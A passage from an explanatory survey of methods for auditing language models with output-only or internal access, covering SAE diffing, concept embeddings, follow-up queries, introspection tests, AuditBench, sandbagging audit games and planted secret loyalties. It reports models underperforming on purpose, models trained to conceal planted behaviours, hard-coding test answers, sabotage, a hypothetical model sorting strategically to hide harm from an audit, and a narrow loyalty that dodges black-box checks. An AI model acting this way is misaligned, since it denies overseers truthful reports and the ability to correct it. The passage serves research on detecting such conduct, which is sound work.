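The researchers also looked for features in prompts that increasingly occurred together with particular features in replies. One pair suggested that when users ask for role-play, newer models more often describe objects as if they were alive. The researchers tested this with 185 new role-play prompts, and the judge found that such descriptions became more common across the generations, with GPT-5 producing them almost every time. They had picked this pair from about 70 largely out of interest, so the result shows that the method can produce a testable idea, but not how many of the other pairs would be confirmed by a similar test.

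### Cost and accuracy compared with a prompted model

Generating hypotheses with the SAE took about 2 to 8 times fewer tokens than with a language model alone. The table gives the totals in millions of tokens.

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| A fine-tuned model against the original | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
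| One model with and without an added system prompt | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The saving is largest when the auditor compares many models, because the reader processes each reply once and the auditor can reuse the activations in every comparison. A prompted model has to process the replies again each time.

These figures exclude the judge's tokens. Checking ten hypotheses on 1,000 replies from each of ten models takes 100,000 judgments. Even at 400 tokens each, that is 40 million tokens, more than either method uses to find the hypotheses. The saving on a complete audit is therefore much smaller, unless the auditor checks only a sample.

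Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved both approaches in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* and compared them on prompts that had not been used to generate the hypotheses. They gave the reader each prompt along with the reply, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one. They then gave a judge the prompt and both models' replies, with the replies in random order, and the judge chose the reply that showed the behaviour more strongly.

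They also split the difference in frequency into two measures. Frequency is how often the behaviour appears in either reply, and accuracy is how often the judge then picks the model that the hypothesis names:

difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. An auditor looking for rare but dangerous replies would care far more about the first.

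On these measures the two approaches performed about equally well, but the prompted model gave more general descriptions. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the prompted model's description was that the newer version used tables to organise information, while the SAE method detected more pipe and hyphen characters. Both were right, as a direct count showed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

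Another test used a small Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected harmful advice, but only the prompted model detected that the average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The SAE processes one token's embedding at a time, so it has no obvious feature for the length of a whole reply.

Cost and fine detail are therefore stronger reasons than accuracy to use a reader model. Auditors can also keep a copy of Llama and its SAE and apply the same 65,536 features to text from next year's models, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a model that auditors prompt through an API.

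### The text and its author

Suppose a feature for "expresses uncertainty" activates on 40% of one model's replies and 20% of another's, and the judge confirms the difference. The auditor has learned that the first model writes uncertain-sounding text more often. Its internal confidence may be no lower than the second model's, because training may have led it to add "I might be wrong" even when that confidence is very high.

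Feature labels can blur this distinction. The search for repetitive replies relied on a feature that responds to repeated text, and it would respond the same way if a person had typed it. But the feature's label, "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop", sounds like a diagnosis of the writer.

A reader model has the same limit as an embedding endpoint. It gives identical results for identical replies, even if the models that wrote them represented different concepts while writing. An SAE trained on the closed model's own hidden embeddings could reveal that difference, but it requires white-box access.

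Kempf and colleagues tested a case close to this limit, a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user was female. Both methods missed the assumption and found only side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed replies. When Kempf and colleagues examined the replies, they found that the model had never stated the assumption. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave it occasion to, so better-chosen prompts might have helped. But if a concept never affects the text, no prompt will reveal it to a reader.

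An auditor can still establish what triggers a behaviour by testing a pattern on new prompts. Jiang and colleagues did this with Tulu 3, an open model whose training data is public. Using their features, they found that certain mathematics prompts in the data tended to have replies containing "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new problems in varied formats and found that Tulu 3 had learned the phrase. Problems with several parts and a named or described character triggered it, sometimes even when the task was programming. The Llama model they used for comparison never produced it. Outsiders rarely have a closed model's training data, but they can still test new prompts this way through an API.

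### The reader's blind spots

A reader can also miss concepts that are plainly in the text. The SAE may have no feature for them, especially if it is small. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their tests with a 16,000-feature SAE on Gemma 2 2B, they did not find a link they had planted between Croatian text and emojis, and none of the SAE's labels mentioned "Croatian" or "Slavic". Even when a general feature exists, it may stay inactive on some examples because a more specific feature activates instead, a problem known as feature absorption.

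The SAE's provider may also have removed features. Goodfire filtered out features linked to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before offering the SAE through its own API. These are among the features a safety auditor most wants to find. According to McGrath and colleagues, Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features from the 70B model's SAE, including features that never activated. Most of the harmful features it removed concerned graphic descriptions of crimes. Safety researchers could ask for the full SAE.

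Jiang and colleagues suggest that this filtering may explain why 4,015 features, 6.1% of the total, had no label. A removal rate of 3.5% would account for a little over half of them. The published weights may include features that the API didn't offer. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists one from the same SAE with the label "provide harmful output", though Goodfire may not have removed that one.

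The method did poorly on sexually explicit language in one of the search tests. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards ranking the relevant texts first, the SAE scored 0.063, compared with 0.436 for an OpenAI embedding model combined with a language model. The SAE did have a feature for erotic narratives, so missing features may not fully explain the low score. A low count for such a concept is not evidence that a model rarely writes about it.

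Labels are another source of error. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses SAE features as evidence alongside a closed model's predictions about clinical trials. It tested whether a second language model, given only a feature's label, could identify the passages that activate that feature. Only 46% of the labels passed, and 25% passed a harder version. Labels for individual neurons passed less often, at 25% and 7%.

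Goodfire's API accepted at most 2,048 tokens, so Jiang and colleagues analysed only shorter texts. The company has since retired the API, but auditors with enough hardware can run the published weights themselves. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed records of the board game Diplomacy that Qwen3-235B had played during training. Each record was about 50,000 tokens long, so they cut it into overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens. Their reader, Gemma 3 27B with about 262,000 features, can detect a promise and a later betrayal separately, but it can't connect them if they are too far apart to fit in one piece.

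Yan and colleagues also tested whether the findings helped people. Three developers of the game environment judged most hypotheses from grouped SAE features to be clear and worth exploring. Yet after a second study, the researchers concluded that seemingly interesting and helpful features may harm people's understanding, and that only some were useful in practical tasks.

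## Deriving concept dimensions from a model's answers

Psychologists usually can't read a concept from a person's neurons, so they infer it from the person's choices. If people keep grouping milk with wine rather than with bread, they are probably paying attention to whether something is a drink. With enough choices, a researcher can compute a vector for every object. The same procedure works on an API-only model because it requires only the model's completions.

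*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes the task that later studies adopted, in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. The third object supplies a context for comparing the other two. For example, people might pair "tomato" with "milk" when the third object is "table", since both are food, but perhaps not when it is "wine".

Du, Fu and colleagues gave this task to two closed models, GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They worked from the models' choices mainly because large models are often proprietary or too big to examine directly.

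### One triplet with numbers

The method gives each object a vector x, with one number per dimension and no negative numbers. Picking the odd one out of three objects amounts to picking the most similar pair. If the objects are i, j and k, the method assumes that the probability of pairing i with j is

P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

This is the softmax function again, applied to three dot products instead of a vocabulary of logits. Take four objects and three dimensions:

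| Object | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wine | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For tomato, milk and table, the dot product of tomato and milk is 2 and the other two dot products are 0. The exponentials are 7.4, 1 and 1, so table is the odd one out with a probability of 79%. If wine replaces table, the dot product of milk and wine is 4, and its exponential is 54.6. Tomato is now the odd one out with a probability of 87%, and the probability of pairing it with milk falls to 12%, although their vectors have not changed.

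In practice the researcher knows the choices and has to find the vectors. The software starts from random vectors and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A penalty on the size of the vectors' entries pushes most of them to zero, as in a sparse autoencoder.

These constraints affect which dimensions appear. If all the vectors rotate together, their dot products stay the same, and so does the probability of every choice. For example, a quarter turn in the first two dimensions moves tomato to (0, 2, 0), milk to (−2, 1, 0) and wine to (−2, 0, 0). The ban on negative numbers rules this version out, and the penalty favours versions with many zeros. The choices therefore give information about the objects' similarity, but finding a separate "food" dimension depends partly on the assumption that concepts are sparse and never negative.

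### 66 dimensions from 4.7 million choices

Du and colleagues used 1,854 everyday objects, which form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. They collected the models' choices for 4.7 million of these (0.44%), using a set that 12,340 people had already judged. Each pair of objects therefore appeared together about eight times on average. GPT-3.5 received the objects' names and short descriptions, while Gemini received photographs.

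The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match an existing embedding of the human choices. The table compares the three.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest accuracy possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Correlation between predicted and measured similarity of 48 objects | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
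| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that are easy to name | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 | 42 | – |

Guessing would predict a third of the choices correctly, so the embeddings close most of the gap between chance and the highest possible accuracy. Those limits are lower than one would expect, given that the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0.01. At that setting a model should nearly always repeat its answer, so random sampling alone is unlikely to explain the inconsistency.

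The researchers named each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest values on it and agreeing on a word or two. Many names were the same for models and people, such as "animal-related" and "food-related". The models also had narrower dimensions, such as "frozen treats" and "livestock", while only the human embedding had dimensions for red, white and black. GPT-3.5 was not given the photographs, so its lack of colour dimensions may reflect its input more than how it represents objects. Gemini was given them and still had no dimension for a specific colour.

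Du and colleagues also compared the embeddings with brain scans of four people who had looked at thousands of photographs. They measured whether photographs that were close together in an embedding also produced similar activity in small regions of the brain. GPT-3.5's embedding did about 60% as well as the human one, and Gemini's about 85%. When they used the embeddings to predict activity at each point in the brain, GPT-3.5's did about 90% as well as the human one, and Gemini's almost matched it.

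Some of this agreement may come from a third model, CLIP, which matches images with captions. The photographs in the brain study were new, so the researchers used CLIP's features to estimate where each one belonged in each embedding. CLIP can't account for all of the agreement, because Gemini's embedding outperformed CLIP's own in brain regions that respond to scenes, bodies and faces.

### How well choices match hidden embeddings

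Dimensions that resemble people's are evidence of human-like behaviour, but an auditor of a closed model wants to know whether they match the model's hidden embeddings. Researchers can test that only on open models.

Du and colleagues made this comparison for 48 objects. For Llama 3.1-8B, the similarities from its choices correlated at 0.55 with those from its last-layer embeddings, so one set accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. For Qwen2-VL, which also takes images, the correlation was 0.38, but this figure is harder to interpret because the embeddings came from the part of the model that processes images, not from the language layers that produce the answer.

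Qwen2-VL's choices agreed with human similarities much better than its image embeddings did (0.70 compared with 0.42). Du and colleagues regard results like this as support for using choices to study closed models. But these results also give auditors a reason for caution, because a model's answers can look more human than the vectors behind them. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that Llama 3 70B's hidden embeddings can also predict human choices on triplets of the same kind, but that doesn't establish that the embeddings match the model's own choices.

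Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, ran a much larger test, with eight open models and 5,000 nouns. In one task, a model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Pairing each noun with every other noun once took 313 rounds, or about 1.6 million requests per model. In the other task, the model gave five words associated with a noun, and repeated this 126 times for each noun.

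Each noun then had a row of counts recording which words the model had chosen for it. The researchers treated two nouns as similar if their rows were similar, and compared these similarities with those between the nouns' hidden embeddings at each layer. The choices among 16 words matched the hidden embeddings substantially better than the free associations did. In free association, a model can answer with any word, so the rows for two related nouns may share few words.

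The researchers also tried to predict the hidden similarities of nouns they had left out of the fitting. The model's choices improved on predictions from two older language models and from the average of the other seven models' hidden embeddings. The comparison with the seven models matters most to an auditor, because it means that a model's answers contain information about its internal geometry that the auditor couldn't get by averaging open surrogates.

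This evidence concerns single nouns. A behavioural embedding assigns one vector to "tomato" regardless of context, so it can't show what a model represented at a given moment, such as whether it treated a request it refused as malicious.

The result also depends on the question the model is asked. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared three ways of measuring the similarity of objects from a language model's answers. Similarities based on lists of the objects' features, as checked by the model, accounted for 78% of the variation in distances derived from human odd-one-out choices. Similarities based on the model's direct ratings of pairs accounted for only 14%. An auditor could therefore draw very different conclusions about the same model depending on which task they used.

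A model that answers strategically could distort the embedding without lowering its accuracy. Suppose an auditor replaces the objects with requests, such as "repair a lock", "pick a neighbour's lock" and "steal a parcel". A model that sorts them by harm would pick the repair as the odd one out. A strategic model could hide this distinction by sorting by topic and picking the parcel. If it did so every time, the fitted embedding would have no dimension for harm. The auditor's usual check would not detect the problem, because the embedding would still predict new choices well if the model also made those by topic.

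### Follow-up questions as features

An auditor can also collect features for a single answer by asking the model about it. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) do this with a method called QueRE in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*. After a model answers a question, they ask it roughly 50 follow-up questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", each in a separate request, and record the probability of "yes" as opposed to "no". They then train a linear predictor on these probabilities, using examples labelled by whether the original answer was right.

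The predictor needs only a stable relationship between the model's replies to the follow-ups and the labels, so the replies don't have to be true. For example, if the model is more likely to call its answer unbiased when the answer is wrong, the predictor gives that follow-up a negative weight.

The 50 features are closely related to a small part of one row of the extended logit matrix that Golowich and colleagues studied. The question and answer are the history, and the follow-ups are the futures.

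The table gives AUROC for predicting whether an answer is correct. The hidden-embedding predictor is also linear and uses the embedding of the last token.

| Benchmark | QueRE on Llama 3 8B | Hidden embeddings of Llama 3 8B | QueRE on GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open questions) | 0.948 | 0.652 | 0.678 |
| SQuAD (open questions about a text) | 0.949 | 0.699 | 0.711 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 0.840 | 0.786 | 0.778 |
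| HaluEval (invented content) | 0.678 | 0.605 | 0.653 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.833 | 0.891 | 0.700 |
| WinoGrande (filling a blank) | 0.533 | 0.593 | 0.617 |
| DHate (hate speech) | 0.858 | 0.978 | 0.748 |

A model's outputs can't contain more information than its internals, because the model computes its reply to every follow-up question from hidden embeddings. QueRE did far better than the hidden embeddings on the first two benchmarks, but the comparison predictor used only one hidden embedding, whereas QueRE combined results from about 50 further runs of the model. On Natural Questions, a single question about the model's confidence, asked after it had answered, gave an AUROC of 0.850. A probe that read the hidden embeddings while the model processed that question would have had access to the same information.

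The pattern is reversed on DHate. With the larger Llama 3 70B, the hidden embeddings predicted correctness perfectly, while QueRE reached only 0.790. The model contained the information, but 50 general questions did not elicit it.

The advantage was also much smaller on closed models, the ones an auditor would need QueRE for. With GPT-4o-mini, QueRE did slightly worse on both open-ended benchmarks than asking the original question ten times and measuring how often the answers agreed.

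Because the features mean the same thing for every model, a predictor trained on one model can be used on another. Sam and colleagues trained a predictor on Llama 3 8B's replies to SQuAD questions and applied it to the 70B model, where its AUROC was 0.830. A probe on hidden embeddings would have needed a map between the two models' embedding spaces.

QueRE can also detect some hidden instructions. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini system prompts telling it to answer questions wrongly or put bugs into code. A linear classifier distinguished these versions from normal ones with 93% accuracy on BoolQ and 100% on programming problems. Accuracy was only 54% when the added prompt was a harmless one asking the model to be helpful and cautious, so the classifier doesn't simply react to any change in the prompt. However, training it requires labelled examples from a model that is already misbehaving.

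If an API returns no probabilities, the auditor can ask each follow-up several times and count the replies. This takes far fewer queries than sampling to recover the last layer, since only two answers matter and neither has to be rare. Sam and colleagues simulated this for GPT-3.5 on HaluEval and lost less than two points of AUROC. But the full method had reached only 0.589 there, so a two-point loss would be more than a fifth of its lead over chance.

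They also derived how the error in the predictor's weights shrinks as the data grow:

error ∝ 1/√n + √n/k

n is the number of labelled examples and k is the number of samples per follow-up. More examples reduce the first term but increase the second, so k has to grow faster than √n. With 1,000 examples, 50 follow-ups per example and 20 samples per follow-up, the auditor would need a million requests.

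QueRE's features are not concepts. When the researchers replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated text, the probabilities were still useful, although usually less so. A large weight on "Are your responses free from bias?" is therefore not evidence that bias played a part in the model's answer. Sam and colleagues say they treat the features as abstract inputs, not explanations. QueRE can replace a probe for a property that the auditor has labels for, but it doesn't produce named dimensions like those of Du and colleagues.

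### Asking the model which concepts it is using

The simplest method is to ask the model directly, but its answers are weak evidence. If Claude refuses a question about chemistry and an auditor asks which concepts led to the refusal, Claude will usually give a plausible answer. It can do this whether or not the answer is correct, because models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts.

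To test such reports, a researcher needs to know the model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, created a known state by adding concept vectors for words such as "dust" to Claude's hidden embeddings. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one.

A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. The order matters because adding a vector for dust makes the model more likely to write "dust", and it could then infer the injection from the out-of-place word in its own output.

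Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. Injecting the vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

Most trials failed. For example, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm. The results also depended on how the prompt explained the experiment. When it asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Even successful replies included details, such as how the thought felt, that Lindsey couldn't verify and that the model may have made up.

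In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that a "yes" in the experiment could be a response either to the altered activations or to the model's unusual state, because every injection trial involved both. They therefore added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept.

The researchers didn't have Anthropic's access to Claude, so they had to use open models. Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But both models also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. They still failed to distinguish injections from prompt changes when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer.

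Singh and colleagues found a different problem in an earlier type of experiment, in which researchers labelled sentences according to a model's own hidden embeddings, showed the model some examples, and asked it to label new ones. Simple classifiers that used only the sentences' input vectors did at least as well as the model, even though the task seemed to require access to the model's internal state. When Singh and colleagues made the labels independent of the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

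They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack the ability. They also set a higher standard than Lindsey, because they want evidence that a model represents facts about its own representations. Lindsey claims only a limited and unreliable functional ability, and leaves a direct demonstration of such representations to future work. An auditor does not need to settle that question if the model names the right concept. But research summarised in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) found that models can notice a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

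Smaller models give even less reason to trust direct answers. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that injecting vectors into Llama 3.1-8B made it more likely to say yes to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. This shift fully explained the model's apparent success at detecting the injections. It did better when asked which of ten sentences had received the injection, a task where saying yes was no help. It identified the right sentence up to 88% of the time, but only if the injection was in an early layer.

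Ferrara (*Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, 2026) asked eight open models whether their computation had been altered. Their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, which is no better than guessing. In two of the models, a linear probe on the same activations detected the change with 75% and 96% accuracy, so the activations contained this information. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it stated lower confidence after an intervention (AUROC 0.647). This fits the approach of Sam and colleagues, who train on graded numbers instead of assuming the model's statements are true.

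Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters, so the result doesn't contradict Lindsey's findings on Claude. Training can also create the ability to report interventions, since a model that Ferrara fine-tuned for this task did it almost perfectly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and where it locates it. By contrast, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and remained detectable in its activations. After training, the model could name the state without error, but without that training its reports hardly differed from those in control trials.

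All of these researchers could compare a model's answers with a state they had measured or created. An auditor who uses an API can't, because checking a report about hidden embeddings requires access to them. With that access, the auditor could use a probe instead of relying on the report.

Reports about behaviour are easier to check. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. An auditor can test such predictions through an API by running the prompts. If Claude's stated reason for refusing is the word "acid", the auditor can remove the word and try again. If Claude still refuses, its explanation was wrong or incomplete. If it now answers, the word mattered, but Claude may have inferred this from the conversation, as any other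 model could.

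## Finding planted behaviours with and without internal access

When an audit finds nothing wrong with a model, the auditor can't tell whether the model is sound or the audit missed something. To measure how much internal access helps, researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model, give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and compare how often the auditor finds it with different tools.

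*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 sets of tools on 56 models with planted behaviours. The auditor did best with tools that don't use a model's internals. Other experiments are less encouraging for auditors who have only a model's outputs, because the behaviours were harder to provoke or the model may have detected that it was being tested.

### 56 models with a known secret

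Each AuditBench model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third invents citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

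The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a model had shown the behaviour. They then trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger procedure. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of concealment. All of them still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

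The auditor was an agent (a language model that chooses its own next steps) built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the target model until the agent had written 25,000 tokens, not counting what its tools returned, and then listed ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess captured the behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

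This scoring is lenient because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. An agent that ignored the target and always listed the same ten common faults would succeed whenever one of them was right. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. The differences between tools are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

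Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in a smaller test of the audits that Anthropic runs before a release. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the researchers had not trained those three models to hide the sabotage.

### Thirteen sets of tools

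With every set of tools, the agent could chat with the target, which includes writing system prompts and holding long conversations. One set offered only this, and each of the others added one tool.

Three of the added tools changed the format of the prompt. A chat model processes a conversation as a single text, in which markers show where each speaker's turn begins. Normally the model writes only the assistant's turns. The tools worked as follows:

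- In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there.
- In text completion, the auditor leaves out the markers, and the model continues a raw text as if it were any document.
- In user sampling, the auditor ends the text with the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model writes what it expects a user to say.

A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as the assistant may reveal it in these other formats.

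Each of the three also had a batched version, in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, the software ran the target on all of them, and the agent received all the results at once. Another tool provided summaries of test conversations by Petri, an automated auditor that expands short instructions into long scenarios.

The other five tools needed white-box access: an SAE, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about a hidden embedding.

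| Tool added to chat | Access it needs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Completions | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or user sampling, one prompt at a time | Control of the prompt format | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | Completions | 30.9% |
| Text completion in batches | Control of the prompt format | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches | Control of the prompt format | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | Control of the prompt format | 51.6% |
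| Steering towards honesty | Write access to hidden embeddings | 22.3% |

Small differences in the table mean little. If all 896 runs were independent, the standard error of each rate would be about 1.6 percentage points, but the real uncertainty is larger because runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together. This uncertainty is still far too small to explain the batched tools' lead.

White-box tools helped with one class of models. With the weaker concealment, the five tools averaged 46.9% on models trained on documents, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained on demonstrations, both figures were about 34%. With the stronger concealment, white-box tools lowered the agent's score by 3.5 points on document models and 3.8 on demonstration models. Activation oracles and a steering vector derived from prefilled replies did best. The SAE and the logit lens gave little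 benefit on any class.

Text completion's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. In batches, it found 86.6% of the behaviours in document models with weaker concealment and 82.6% in those with stronger concealment. Since the four classes are the same size, the overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on demonstration models. The tool suits document models unusually well because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour can produce similar ones when it continues a raw text.

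On demonstration models with stronger concealment, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than plain chat. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which class of model best resembles future commercial models. They also warn that planting a narrow behaviour through fine-tuning may leave clearer internal traces than a fault that develops gradually. If so, all 56 models would be easier to audit with internal access than a model with a real fault.

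### Why evidence did not always help

A tool can provide a useful clue without leading the agent to the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

SAEs did help with some individual models. One document model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting. With the SAE, it found features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either batches of prefilled replies or batches of raw text.

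In many other cases the agent didn't use a good tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it could complete raw text one prompt at a time, it never did. It then succeeded only about 15% of the time on document-model behaviours that the batched version of the tool reliably revealed. With prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the target would probably have chosen anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as usual, and in half of these runs it pursued ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. With the summaries, the agent identified a model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it identified concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead of the planted behaviours.

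The agent also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. In a model that hard-coded the expected test results for impossible programming problems, the SAE detected features for the input and output formats of programming contests. Someone who already knew the secret would see the connection, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

The design of the white-box tools may have added to the problem, because the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracles always returned readings from the same 50 general prompts, and the agent couldn't apply them to a conversation of its choice. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, perhaps because nothing in the fixed prompts activated that behaviour. In the versions with weaker concealment, batched user sampling revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on the document model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration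 model. The target wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

AuditBench therefore compares particular tools rather than levels of access. An auditor with a model's weights can also use every output-only tool, and could read the hidden embeddings for any of those batched prompts that produced odd output. The agent was also a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that tool design may matter less as agents improve.

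### "Black-box" tools that an API may not offer

The three best tools in AuditBench are black-box in that they read only outputs, but many API customers couldn't use them. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the chat tools as similar to what most language model APIs provide. Prefilling, text completion and user sampling go beyond this.

Prefilling works only if the provider accepts an unfinished reply for the model to continue. Text completion needs an endpoint that takes raw text, and user sampling needs a way to end the prompt at the start of a user's turn. If the provider accepts only finished messages and its software adds all the markers, an auditor can use none of the three. The auditor has to check which methods are available for each model, and a provider can withdraw access to them, as some did with log-probabilities.

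The AuditBench result that applies to a customer limited to finished messages is 35.5%. Such a customer may do better by sending questions in batches. Batching could account for much of the improvement, since changing the format without batching brought none. But Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test batches of ordinary chat messages, so it's unclear how much an auditor would gain from sending 100 varied questions in the normal format.

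### Models that underperform on purpose

An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour can try many guesses, but one who has to decide whether a particular test result is honest must also avoid false accusations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this kind of judgement in December 2025 with a game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* summarises the results, and two of the researchers, Taylor and Bloom, give a fuller account.

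One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a trigger, and the other three were benign. Some of the five also had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests. It spent 160 hours working with transcripts, special prompts and probes, then another 80 hours when it was allowed to train the models.

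The second team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three benign models was underperforming. It saw only a 25% chance that a model that was in fact underperforming was doing so, and described that model as the only one that should be deployed.

Output-only methods had very little success. One underperforming model imitated a weaker model so closely that its transcripts showed no sign of deliberate mistakes. Prompts meant to make models admit to underperforming didn't reliably distinguish underperforming models from benign ones. The team had easily caught a different model in a practice game because its errors were obviously intentional.

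Probes were more promising. The team trained them to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, and on several tests the probes gave high scores to Cedar, an underperforming model. But they also gave high scores to Baobab, a benign model that used double negatives, and they failed on Oak, the other underperforming model, which also used double negatives. Taylor and Bloom say they still don't understand why the probes missed Oak.

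The researchers tried SAEs only after the answers were known, so SAEs can't explain the outcome of the game. Using them, the researchers found some suspicious features for errors, hedging and refusal that were more active in the underperforming models. Taylor and Bloom describe this work as fairly quick and open to personal interpretation, so it is weaker evidence than a blind test would be.

Training was the most effective intervention, and a single worked example from the test restored the underperforming models' full performance every time. Training sometimes also improved benign models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. An auditor could still use training to better estimate what a model can do, even without knowing whether it had underperformed. But this requires permission to train the model, which outside testers don't always have.

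This game is stronger evidence against relying on outputs than for relying on internals. The team had probes from the beginning and still misjudged four of the five models. Five models are also too few to give a reliable success rate, since coin tosses would get at most one right about 19% of the time.

The models may also have been unrealistic, because they had learned to underperform without having to reason about it. A model that decided by itself to underperform might have to work out when and how. That could leave traces in its written reasoning, which would make it easier to catch from outputs. It might also have clearer internal representations of what it was doing, which would help a probe.

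### Loyalties that output tests missed

Besides imitation, a behaviour can escape an output-only audit by being so specific that the auditor never creates the situation in which it appears. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a secret loyalty to one politician in Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. The models encouraged harmful action when a user expressed extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on, and otherwise behaved normally.

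The behaviour appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions, but in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about another politician.

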